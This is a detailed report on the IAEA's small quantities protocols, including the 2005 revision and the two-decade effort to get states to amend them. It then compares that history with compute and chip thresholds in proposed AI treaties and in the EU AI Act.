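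The US representative, George Glass, said that the existing text had serious weaknesses and that Washington was reluctant to approve more protocols containing them. He said states that had negotiated in good faith "should not be penalized" for the timing of their request, but that the Board couldn't approve flawed texts indefinitely. The European Union and Australia had also resisted the new exemption. Egypt's ambassador complained that governments were keener to get more inspections in Saudi Arabia than to get Israel to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. EU diplomats said Saudi Arabia would accept fuller inspections only if other states with protocols did the same.

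The last objection had some merit, because the government was asking for a standard exemption on standard terms, and other states with the same exemption were under no pressure to accept stricter terms. A new standard text avoided this problem because it would apply to every state with small holdings, without implying suspicion of any one of them.

The Board agreed in June that the protocol in its existing form was a weakness, but it did not choose a remedy. It asked the staff for more information on what each option would involve and said it had to decide promptly. By the end of that month it had approved agreements with protocols for 90 states, though not all were in force.

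### The decision of 20 September 2005

Over the summer Jacek Bylica, the Board's vice-chairman, held many of the consultations with member states. The main worry was cost, both to the IAEA's budget and to governments that had never set up a national accounting system. According to Mayhew, states also considered whether to act on a structural weakness alone or wait until a problem appeared in a particular country. IAEA staff held a seminar in early September to answer technical, legal and financial questions. In his *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* of 19 September 2005, ElBaradei urged the Board to decide at that session if possible.

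The Board did so the next day. According to the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006), which reproduces the revised text, the Board decided to keep small quantities protocols as part of the safeguards system, with the changes set out in ElBaradei's report. From then on it would approve only protocols based on the revised text. It also called on states with the original text to amend it, or to rescind the protocol if they no longer qualified.

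The decision was almost certainly by consensus. The IAEA's announcement mentions no vote, and Mayhew writes that the Board approved the change "with seemingly no contention". By contrast, an advisory committee that the Board had set up in June to look for ways to strengthen safeguards had failed to agree on a single recommendation by 2007. Mayhew attributes the difference partly to preparation, since the staff brought the Board a well-explained weakness and finished wording to correct it, while the committee never settled on a programme of work.

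### Why the Board kept an exemption

The IAEA's summary of the decision gives no reason for keeping the protocol. The best evidence of governments' reasons is the worries about cost in the months before the decision. An IAEA official told the Arms Control Association that a revised protocol was not meant to be "tantamount to rescinding" the old one, but would still remove the "key limitations".

The IAEA itself, which had 247 inspectors, could have managed the routine visits. In 2003 it carried out 2,363 inspections, which took 9,260 person-days, or about four each. One extra inspection a year in each of the 76 states that had a protocol in force by September 2005 would have added roughly 3% to the number of inspections. Travel to so many distant countries would have made these visits more costly than average, and the staff would have had more reports to process.

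The burden of paperwork on small governments is a stronger argument, as it probably was in the 1970s. Once the IAEA has an opening inventory, regular reports on a stock that almost never changes add little. ElBaradei's preferred option would have given the agency a better chance of noticing gradual changes, but the Board's choice gave it the most important missing evidence with much less work for the states.

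Abolishing the protocols might also have been harder than amending them. Each protocol is an agreement between the IAEA and one state, so the Board could only ask states to give theirs up. A government with no nuclear programme would presumably accept a modest amendment more readily than the full procedures.

### The two texts compared

The revised text keeps the one-page form and the same quantity limits, but it changes the condition about facilities and leaves many more Part II articles in force. As in the original text, each article number is one lower than the matching paragraph number in INFCIRC/153.

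| Subject | Original text (1974) | Revised text (2005) | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity limits | Paragraph 37 limits | Unchanged | 36 |
| Facility condition | No nuclear material in a facility | No decision to build a facility or authorise one | In the protocol itself |
| Initial report | Suspended | Required | 61 |
| Regular accounting reports | Suspended | Suspended | 62 to 66 |
| Annual report on imports and exports | Required | Required | 33 |
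| Special reports, for instance of unusual losses | Suspended | Required | 67 |
| Ad hoc inspections | Suspended | Allowed | 70 |
| Routine inspections | Suspended | Suspended | 71 |
| Special inspections | Suspended | Allowed | 72 |
| Design information | Required, with no early deadline | Required in full once the state decides to build | 41 |

The articles that stay in force under the revised text include Article 70 and Articles 72 to 76, but not Article 71. Article 71 matches paragraph 72 of INFCIRC/153, which gives the IAEA its right to make routine inspections, so routine inspections remain suspended. The omission of Articles 77 to 81, on how often and how intensively the IAEA may carry out these inspections, and Article 83, on making some of them unannounced, confirms this reading. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Closes Safeguards Loophole* also reports that the new text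 does not provide for routine inspections or regular accounting reports.

After the Board had approved the draft, the staff removed two articles in response to comments from member states. The IAEA numbers them 58 and 69, which match the general clauses that introduce the sections on reports and inspections and refer to everything in those sections. If they had stayed, somebody could have argued that states still had to send the IAEA all the regular reports, or that it could still make routine inspections. An IAEA official told the Arms Control Association that the articles were deleted to avoid appearing to create unintended new duties, and that the two requirements would have added nothing substantial.

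The original text kept Article 41, on design information, in force. The revised text drops it from the list, but a decision to build a facility now ends the suspension altogether, so every article on design information applies from that moment. The state must also notify the IAEA as soon as it has made the decision. This brought states with small quantities protocols under the rule that the Board had adopted in 1992. According to the same official, only "a few countries" with protocols had existing or planned facilities in 2005, and they would have to give their protocols up.

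The new initial report also makes the annual trade report more useful, because the IAEA can add imports to the opening stock. If a state declares 9 tonnes of pure natural uranium and later reports importing 2 tonnes, the agency can now see that the state has passed the limit and can send inspectors to check.

The revised text is much weaker against a state that lies. The country with 15 tonnes could declare 8 tonnes in one warehouse and keep the other 7 somewhere else. Ad hoc inspectors would start from the places named in the report, count 8 tonnes and find nothing wrong. To look elsewhere, they would need either the wider access of an Additional Protocol or grounds for a special inspection and, normally, the state's agreement. But the state would have to put a false figure in writing, which would give the IAEA a specific statement to disprove if other evidence turned up.

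The Board's decision did not change any protocol already in force. Each of the 76 states that had one in September 2005 kept the original text until that state agreed to amend or rescind it. On 29 September a committee of the General Conference, the annual meeting of the IAEA's member states, agreed on a paragraph encouraging them to do so, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Sixth Meeting* (2006). The paragraph also asked the staff to help these states, including those that were not IAEA members, set up and maintain their accounting systems "through available resources".

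## 2005 to 2026: persuading states to give up the original exemption

Neither the IAEA nor a government can change a protocol alone, so in September 2005 the Board authorised the Director General to offer the revised text to each of the 76 states with a protocol already in force. A government that didn't reply kept the 1974 terms.

By the end of 2025, after two decades of letters, visits and resolutions, 11 states still had the original text. By then the IAEA had stopped drawing safeguards conclusions for them, one of the few steps it could take without their consent.

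### Amending or rescinding a protocol

To leave the original protocol, a state can amend it to the revised text if it still has little nuclear material and has not decided to build a facility. Otherwise it has to rescind the protocol and accept the full procedures.

To amend the protocol, the IAEA writes to the government proposing the revised text, and the government writes back to accept it. The wording is standard, so there is nothing to negotiate, and the Board doesn't have to approve each amendment because it authorised them all in 2005.

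The IAEA's *Amendment to Small Quantities Protocols* (2023), which lists each state's position on 3 May 2023, shows that the Holy See amended its protocol six days after the date of the IAEA's letter. Ecuador and Mali took about four months, Paraguay took nearly 12 years, and Ethiopia took more than 13. Of the 45 states whose letters date from 2005 or 2006, all but Ireland had amended by May 2023, and the median delay was about four years.

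A government may need its parliament or cabinet to approve even a one-page change. In December 2016, Oman signed an agreement to amend its protocol, but the amendment didn't take effect until 2024. The list dates the IAEA's letter to Oman to September 2020, almost four years after Oman signed, so its letter dates don't always mark the agency's first approach.

Fewer states have rescinded their protocols. Eleven had done so by May 2023, including Ghana, Jamaica, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, all four of which had or were building a reactor at the time. A protocol can also stop operating before it is formally rescinded, because the suspension ends when a state no longer meets the conditions. According to the list, this has happened to Syria's protocol.

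### Counting the protocols

The table gives the number of states with each version of the protocol. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the dates when states amended their protocols or brought new ones into force. The other figures are IAEA totals.

| Date | Original text | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 76 | 0 |
| June 2020 | 31* | 63* |
| April 2022 | 26* | 70* |
| September 2022 | 24* | 75 |
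| End of 2023 | 21 | 79 |
| June 2024 | 18 | 81 |
| End of 2024 | 15 | 84* |
| June 2025 | 13 | 86 |
| End of 2025 | 11 | 88* |

Counting the states in the 2023 list gives different totals from the IAEA's, which exclude some of them. The list has 26 states that had received a letter but not amended their protocols, and the series includes only 22 of them. It excludes Cyprus and Ireland because they now apply safeguards under the European Union's joint agreement instead of their national ones. It excludes the Netherlands and the United Kingdom because their protocols relate to territories in Latin America and the Caribbean, under the treaty that bans nuclear weapons in that region. The revised column excludes France and the United States because their protocols also relate to territories there, and Croatia because it too has joined the European Union's agreement.

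The year to June 2025 is a good test of these rules. The IAEA reported that Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia had amended their protocols and that Saudi Arabia had rescinded its own. Cyprus was never in the original column, so that column should lose the other five states, and it does fall from 18 to 13. The revised column gains the other four states that amended their protocols, plus Timor-Leste, whose first safeguards agreement came into force with the revised text.

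The revised column grows faster than the original column shrinks because newcomers like Timor-Leste start with the revised text. Of the 86 states with the revised text in June 2025, 65 had switched from the original and 21 had never had the original. The number of states with some form of the exemption therefore rose, from 94 in June 2020 to 99 at the end of 2025. Guinea and Somalia, whose agreements came into force in 2026, also have the revised text.

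The 2005 figure matches less closely because it counts only the protocols in force that September. The Board had approved others that took effect later, so some of the 31 states with the original text in 2020 were not among the 76.

The latest count comes from the IAEA's safeguards statement for 2025, which the Egyptian news site El Balad summarises in *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. It reports that Grenada, Kyrgyzstan, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia amended their protocols during the year, leaving 11 states with the original text. Taking every state that has since amended or rescinded off the 2023 list also leaves 11:

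- **Caribbean and South America:** Barbados, Dominica, Guyana, and Trinidad and Tobago.
- **Pacific:** Kiribati, Samoa and Solomon Islands.
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Bhutan, Myanmar, Nepal and Yemen.

Judging by El Balad's figures, the IAEA drew a conclusion for all 138 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, so these 11 states must not have had an Additional Protocol in force. The agency therefore had in these countries neither an opening inventory nor the wider access that an Additional Protocol gives.

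### From letters to withheld conclusions

For most of the period, the IAEA could do little more than ask states to give up the original exemption. According to its 2023 list, states made 32 amendments from 2006 to 2011, only 10 from 2012 to 2017, and 19 from 2018 to 2022.

The agency made a concerted push in 2020, with letters to 28 of the states on the list all dated 8 September. The IAEA had probably contacted some of these states before, since its Board had called on all of them to change their protocols in 2005. Four of the 28 (Sudan, Maldives, Belize and Brunei) amended their protocols within a year.

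In September 2022 the General Conference also called on every state with the original text to amend or rescind it, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project. General Conference resolutions can't amend a protocol either, but they show the remaining states that other governments support the change.

The General Conference seems not to have repeated that appeal in 2026. RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026) reports that the September conference adopted none of its five customary resolutions, including the one on safeguards. The article's source is Russia's mission in Vienna, which took part in the talks. Even if the article is right, the Board's 2005 decision still stands.

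The IAEA's remaining option was to change what it says about these states. A safeguards conclusion is the agency's own finding, so it can decline to draw one without anybody's agreement. It moved towards this in three steps:

1. In June 2023 the IAEA (2023) warned in its statement for 2022 that it "may no longer be able" to draw conclusions for states with the original text unless they responded to the Director General's repeated calls.
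2. In July 2024 the IAEA dropped the condition. It told its members that it "will no longer be able to continue" drawing conclusions for such states.
3. In its statement for 2024, published in 2025, the IAEA withheld a conclusion for the first time, from 15 states.

The agency had drawn conclusions for 189 states the year before, including the 21 that then had the original text. According to a table by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), the number of states without a conclusion because of the original text rose from zero to 15 between the two years. One of the 15 received no conclusion even though it had an Additional Protocol.

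The IAEA's August 2025 report gives the reasoning in a footnote, which cites the missing initial reports, the agency's lack of any right to verify, and the "significant lapse of time" since the Board's 2005 decision.

The first two reasons had been true since 1974, yet the IAEA had drawn conclusions about exempt states for decades. An exempt state gave the agency no less evidence in 2024 than in 2023, so only the passage of time was new. The decision therefore looks partly like a penalty for failing to answer. The wording of the 2023 warning supports that reading, because it offered states a way to keep their conclusions.

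A conclusion is meant to describe what the IAEA has been able to establish, which is almost nothing in a country with no inventory and no inspections. On that view, the agency was right to stop drawing conclusions for such countries, and should have stopped much earlier. A government could fairly object that it had kept every promise in a valid agreement and was now losing its conclusion for doing so, but the objection would be stronger if a conclusion were a reward for good behaviour.

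### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia was the most contentious case because it had the clearest nuclear ambitions. The Board approved the Saudi protocol with the original text in June 2005, despite the misgivings of the United States, the European Union and Australia. Three months later, it decided to approve no more protocols with that text.

The date a state signed its agreement could determine which text it got. The Board approved an agreement for Comoros, an island state off East Africa, on 16 June 2005, the same month as Saudi Arabia's. Saudi Arabia signed that month and kept the original text. Comoros did not sign until December, after the rules had changed, and the IAEA lists it among the states with the revised text.

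The original text suited a country planning a reactor, because the suspension could last until the fuel arrived. Saudi Arabia kept its exemption while building a small research reactor in Riyadh.

Saudi Arabia was one of the 28 states the IAEA wrote to in September 2020. Two years later it had still not accepted the revised text, although it had said it intended to introduce nuclear power. In September 2023 a Saudi minister announced that the country would give up the protocol. The Riyadh reactor was nearly finished by then, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). Saudi Arabia rescinded the protocol in the second half of 2024.

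The reactor explains the timing of Saudi Arabia's announcement at least as well as the IAEA's warning of June 2023, which came three months earlier. Loading the reactor's fuel would have ended the suspension anyway, so Saudi Arabia was giving up an exemption that had little time left. It could not have switched to the revised text, because a state with a reactor under construction doesn't qualify. The government also hoped to buy power reactors, which gave it a reason to show suppliers that it accepted ordinary inspections.

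In 2005 Saudi Arabia was reportedly willing to accept fuller inspections only if other states with protocols did too. That condition had largely been met by the end of 2023, when 79 of the 100 states with an operating protocol had the revised text, so Saudi Arabia could no longer complain that the IAEA was singling it out. There is no direct evidence that this influenced the decision.

Rescission brought Saudi Arabia under the full procedures, but not under an Additional Protocol, which it would have to accept separately.

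Palau had far less at stake and moved much faster. The Pacific country, with about 20,000 people and no nuclear industry, amended its protocol on 15 March 2006, 96 days after the date of the IAEA's letter. It was not building anything that the revised text would expose to inspection, and the IAEA had not yet threatened to withhold a conclusion.

### What moved the other states

Very few governments have explained why they changed their protocols, so most of the evidence about what persuaded them comes from the timing of the changes. Eleven states gave up the original text between the IAEA's warning of June 2023 and the end of 2025, but enough states were already doing so before the warning that this is weak evidence it worked.

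The May 2023 list divides the time between the September 2020 letters and the end of 2025 into two periods of about 32 months each, which allows a fairly even comparison.

| | September 2020 to May 2023 | May 2023 to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| States with the original text at the start | 31 | 22 |
| Amended | 9 | 9 |
| Rescinded | 0 | 2 |
| Share that left | 29% | 50% |

Nine states amended in each period. The second nine came from a smaller group that should have been harder to persuade, since the most willing governments had already agreed, so the warning may well have helped. But the two rescissions were by Saudi Arabia and Bolivia, and Bolivia was also building a research reactor. Without these two, 45% of the remaining states gave up the original exemption in the second period, still a faster rate than in the first.

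The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the warning. The IAEA was holding consultations in Geneva, New York and Vienna over the same years, and some governments were finishing procedures they had begun long before. Oman, for example, counts in the second period even though it had signed its amendment in 2016. The pandemic also probably slowed progress in the first period.

If the warning was the main cause of the earlier amendments, the loss of conclusions should have produced another wave. The IAEA published its first list of withheld conclusions in 2025, and two states, Grenada and Kyrgyzstan, amended their protocols in the second half of that year. Two cases are too few to show much, and some governments may need longer. But the agency can withhold a conclusion only once, and a state that has already lost its conclusion has less reason to hurry than one that is about to lose it.

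A missing conclusion is not a finding of wrongdoing, and it also matters more to some governments than to others. It would be awkward for a country that wants to import a reactor and needs suppliers to trust its record, but Samoa or Bhutan would have much less reason to care.

The evidence for rescissions is better. States have tended to give up the exemption when they had a reactor or were about to get one, because under the rules they were going to lose it sooner or later. The IAEA may have affected when they gave it up, but probably not whether they did.

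### Governments with few officials

The states that had not given up the original exemption by the end of 2025 include some of the smallest in the world. The most likely obstacle for them is that no one is assigned to handle safeguards. At the end of 2021, a quarter of the states with a protocol had no named contact for safeguards, so the IAEA had no obvious person to write to. A foreign ministry with a handful of staff can take a long time to answer a letter about a protocol that has required almost nothing for decades.

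Once a country has replied, an official has to find out what nuclear material it has, which can mean asking hospitals, universities, customs officers and companies that use radioactive sources to inspect welds. Many of the containers for such sources have depleted uranium in their shielding. A single container with 20 kg of it would use up a thousandth of the 20-tonne limit, but the country must still include it in the initial report. The same official has to report imports and exports each year and keep the records up to date.

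A lack of administrative capacity can't explain every case. Palau is smaller than Kiribati, Samoa or Solomon Islands, yet it amended its protocol in about three months. Guyana and Trinidad and Tobago have oil and gas income and could presumably assign an official to the work. Yemen and Myanmar have had years of civil war, which is a more likely reason for their failure to respond than a shortage of officials. Governments also have to set priorities, and a safeguards amendment offers almost no domestic benefit.

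Inspection under the revised text should be light for a country like these. INFCIRC/153 entitles the state to at least a week's notice before inspectors come to verify its initial report. The state can object to particular inspectors and send its own officials to accompany those who come. But it also has to give the inspectors visas, which can take some work for a country with few embassies.

In a country with a few shielded containers and some uranium compounds in a university store, the visiting inspectors would find each item, check its label against the report, weigh it where possible and measure its radiation. They could also take environmental samples. INFCIRC/153 doesn't set a yearly number of these ad hoc inspections, but if the stock is small and doesn't change, the IAEA has little reason to come back often.

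The IAEA's own costs would be small. One visit to each of the 21 states that still had the original text at the end of 2023 would have added less than 1% to the 3,136 field verifications it carried out that year, although a trip to Kiribati costs more than a trip to a German power plant.

The IAEA has also tried to reduce the burden on governments. *Safeguards in 2025* lists helping states amend or rescind their protocols among the agency's priorities, alongside much larger tasks such as monitoring Iran. In the year to June 2025, IAEA staff visited Sierra Leone and took part in events for Brunei, Guinea, Micronesia and Solomon Islands. Of these five states, only Solomon Islands still had to be persuaded, because Sierra Leone and Brunei had already amended their protocols and Guinea and Micronesia had never had the original text in force.

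The IAEA's most intensive programme is COMPASS, which the Director General launched in 2020 to strengthen national safeguards authorities and accounting systems. Each participating state gets help tailored to its needs. The IAEA began a new cycle in 2024 with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana, and by November 2026 it had completed the programme's first regular cycle, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

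None of those four countries had the original text when the cycle ended. Ghana had rescinded its protocol in 2012, Cameroon had amended its protocol in 2019, and Bolivia rescinded its protocol in the year it joined. Bangladesh was building a nuclear power plant. COMPASS therefore seems better designed to help states carry out duties they have accepted than to persuade them to accept new ones. That is a sensible use of limited money, since a state with a reactor needs a working accounting system far more than a state with one shielded container. But if a cycle takes about two years and admits four countries, reaching the remaining 11 would take more than five years, even if the programme took nobody else.

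## 2023 to 2026: size limits and exemptions in AI law and treaty proposals

The IAEA sets its limits in kilograms and tonnes. Proposals for controlling advanced AI mostly set limits on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, or on AI chips, the specialised processors that carry out those operations. The European Union has written a training compute threshold into law, but the treaty designs are still researchers' proposals.

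### Operations and chips

Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its output. Researchers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-2.

Chips are usually counted in H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip rated at 989 trillion operations a second in a standard number format. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, assume a faster format but only half the rated speed, which gives about the same figure. At that rate, one H100 performs about 3 × 10^22 operations in a year. A year-long training run of 10^24 FLOP would need about 32 chips, one of 10^25 would need 320, and one of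 10^26 would need 3,200.

Regulators would rather limit a model's abilities than the compute used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. By the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, somebody may already have stolen the model. Compute serves as a substitute because developers can estimate it in advance. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, accordingly expect inspectors to look for unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres.

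Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that advanced chips, like uranium, are a scarce physical input that governments can count and control. By his account, the chip supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each type of dual-use equipment covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. The most advanced AI chips make up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

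Critics of an "IAEA for AI" objected that AI is software, which inspectors can't weigh or lock up. Belfield accepts this for a finished model but not for training, which needs expensive equipment and a lot of electricity.

### Baker's violation of 10,000 to 100,000 chips

The significant quantity sets how large a loss IAEA inspectors must have a good chance of detecting. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) needed a similar figure to estimate whether inspecting AI chips would cost more than IAEA safeguards do. He assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year.

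For scale, Baker cites PaLM, a language model that Google trained on about 6,000 chips over two months. That is equivalent to 1,000 chips for a year, so the low end of his range is ten times the computing used for PaLM. His range has a weaker basis than the significant quantity, which rests on weapons physics, because he was guessing how much computing a dangerous model would need. He did not argue that models trained with less were safe.

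He also assumed that the world had 2.5 billion chips that a violator could use. This was far above production at the time, and he chose it to test whether inspection would stay affordable if the industry grew enormously. Inspectors would choose chips at random from declared lists of serial numbers, then check that each one was present and that nobody had tampered with it. The number they would have to examine in a year is:

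chips to examine = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

*F* is the number of rounds of checks a year, *p* is the chance of detecting a violation, *M* is the number of chips in the violation and *N* is the number in the world. With one round a year and a 90% chance of detection:

- for *M* = 10,000, log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.000004) = about 576,000 chips;
- for *M* = 100,000, log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.00004) = about 57,600 chips.

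Baker rounds these to 580,000 and 58,000. He describes his formula as a variant of one by Yonadav Shavit, another researcher on AI verification, and does not mention the IAEA's sampling rule. But the IAEA's rule gives almost the same answer, within about 65 chips of Baker's for a violation of 10,000 chips.

The results differ slightly because Baker's formula allows for picking the same chip twice. That hardly matters with 2.5 billion chips, but it does in a small store: for the earlier example of 100 plutonium containers, Baker's formula gives 57 checks and the IAEA's gives 44. When the violation is a tiny share of the total, both formulas reduce to about 2.3 × N/M, so the number of checks doubles if the number of chips in the world doubles and halves if the violation is twice as large.

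Baker compared the result with his estimate that IAEA inspectors examine 140,000 items a year, not counting 25,000 seals. His range for chips runs from less than half that number to about four times as many. He also estimated that interruptions from IAEA inspections cost about 0.002% of gross world product in lost nuclear power, and that interruptions from chip inspections would cost about 0.006%, even on the extreme assumption that AI chips produced the world's entire output. He called all of these figures extremely rough.

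Of Baker's assumptions, newer data change the total number of chips most. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use figures from the research group Epoch AI that put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, less than a hundredth of Baker's figure. With that total, inspectors would need to examine only about 4,650 chips to catch a violation involving 10,000 chips, or about 460 to catch one involving 100,000.

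The same data also weaken the assumption that inspectors would have a complete list of chips to sample from, which random sampling requires. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them, but it had identified the buildings that housed only 15% of the total. A treaty would require owners to declare the rest, but inspectors could not sample an undeclared chip.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

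Baker's figure was an input to a cost estimate. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, wrote their numbers into a proposed treaty. The treaty, which the United States and China would lead, aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at every mental task) until it can be done safely.

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in 2025. By the middle of that year, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded this limit, and many of their developers had published them for anyone to download. Published models can't be recalled, so the draft also bans further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP.

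A government must report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it starts and supply the code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP require neither a report nor permission.

A separate hardware limit requires any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, share a fast network connection or work together on a task. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would be just within the limit, but a third in the same building would exceed it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few private individuals.

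Each government would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. The draft has no exemption for small states. A country with no cluster above the limit would presumably submit an empty register, which is still a declaration that inspectors can check.

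Smaller groups of chips may stay where they are and need not be declared, as long as nobody links them into a larger cluster, moves them to avoid monitoring or uses them for banned training. Governments must make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales for signs that somebody is assembling a cluster. Another clause requires 14 days' notice and approval before any transfer of AI chips and sets no minimum, so read literally it covers even a single chip. According to the commentary, however, the draft does not require every sale to be registered.

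Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip threshold partly to fit the agreement's training limits. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where reporting begins, and two years to reach 10^24. For most of those two years, the agreement could depend largely on the owner of an undeclared cluster to report the training. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think models trained with so little compute and current methods are probably harmless.

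These limits imply a much smaller violation than Baker's. At the draft's assumed speed, 10,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in a year, 300 times the banned amount. A year-long run on only 32 chips could break the ban. If inspectors relied on one round of random checks a year, under the IAEA's rule they would examine about 1.4 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of those 32. The draft instead calls for continuous monitoring at every declared site, which could include inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use.

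The head of the treaty's technical body may change the training limits or the cluster size immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and either can veto a change. It may invite other governments to its discussions, but only members can vote. The commentary already suggests that the cluster limit might have to fall to eight H100s.

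The agreement would also need a way to raise the limits once the danger had passed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed nuclear, biological and environmental treaties and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole arrangement. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation created at the start would specify when development could safely resume. States could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a data centre large enough for a leading model.

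### How small a site inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how low an agreement could set a threshold before inspectors could no longer find hidden sites, but they do not propose one of their own. They reviewed eight proposals, four of which named a limit. The table gives the main ones, with processing speeds converted to H100s at the chip's rated speed.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Hardware licensed or monitored above |
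|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 1,000 H100s |

The bans' size limits differ by a factor of 1,000, so there is no agreement comparable to the one IAEA members reached on 8 kg of plutonium.

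A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling towers or water chillers, which stand out on a building of its size. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images and missed all four below it. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a hotel, and 100 H100s with their equipment fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Small sites are also hard to pick out from electricity records, because there are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

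Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody tried to hide them. If someone did, inspectors could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000. This estimate comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the draft agreement's hardware threshold is about 600 times lower than the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect. Below that size, inspectors would depend on sales records, informants and owners' declarations.

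Accounting for chips is hardest when the agreement starts. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, only chips made before the agreement could be missing. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million of these have no traceable owner.

### An agency and a chip agreement

Belfield proposes that governments apply extra scrutiny only to training runs above 10^26 FLOP, which would spare most of the industry. This threshold is a hundred times the level at which the draft agreement bans training runs. He calls it an emerging standard, although the EU's threshold is a tenth as high. A company planning a run above 10^26 FLOP would notify its government in advance and, eventually, submit a risk assessment or wait for approval. A smaller run would need no advance notice, but the developer would still have to test the model before release.

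An International AI Agency would set common standards and check that companies and data centres followed them. It would begin with published documents and remote monitoring, and would inspect the largest data centres only much later, if at all. Belfield points out that the IAEA had existed for thirteen years before it had INFCIRC/153.

States would come under a second instrument, the Secure Chips Agreement, based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain on exports. Members would not sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country unless the agency found that it met the standards. Belfield thinks countries would have to keep complying because chips go out of date within a few years, so a stockpile would soon lose its value. A country that wanted no advanced data centres would have little to lose by staying out.

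The agreement would also need a registry of advanced chips. Belfield estimates that reports from six companies would be enough to start one: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The registry would track each chip from the factory to its destruction, so it would include a small buyer's chips even if the buyer did not have to report them. He expects the agency to consist of US allies, probably without China.

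Belfield wants the 10^26 threshold to rise over time so that it still covers only a few of the largest systems. The draft agreement is more likely to need lower limits, because it is meant to keep models below a dangerous level of ability, and developers can reach that level with less compute as their methods improve.

### The EU's 10^25 line

The EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have applied since August 2025. Article 51 presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

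Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission when a model meets that condition or when the developer knows it will. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Act's introductory recitals assume that developers will know this before training ends, because training takes considerable planning.

Developers above the threshold must evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). Developers below the threshold are exempt from these duties. But Article 53 still requires them, like all providers of general-purpose models, to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training content,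 as guidelines from the European Commission (2025) confirm.

The compute line is also less rigid than the limits in paragraph 37 of INFCIRC/153. A developer above it can try to show that its model's abilities don't pose a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, so a small developer can't rely on the compute figure alone.

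The definition quoted in *Article 51*, from an online edition of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, regardless of size. Paragraph 36 of INFCIRC/153 similarly exempts material according to its use.

Under the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5*, the Commission is to amend the threshold as technology develops. It does this through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that does not require a new act of Parliament. In its 2024 explanation of the rule, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the Commission called 10^25 an initial threshold and said that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk.

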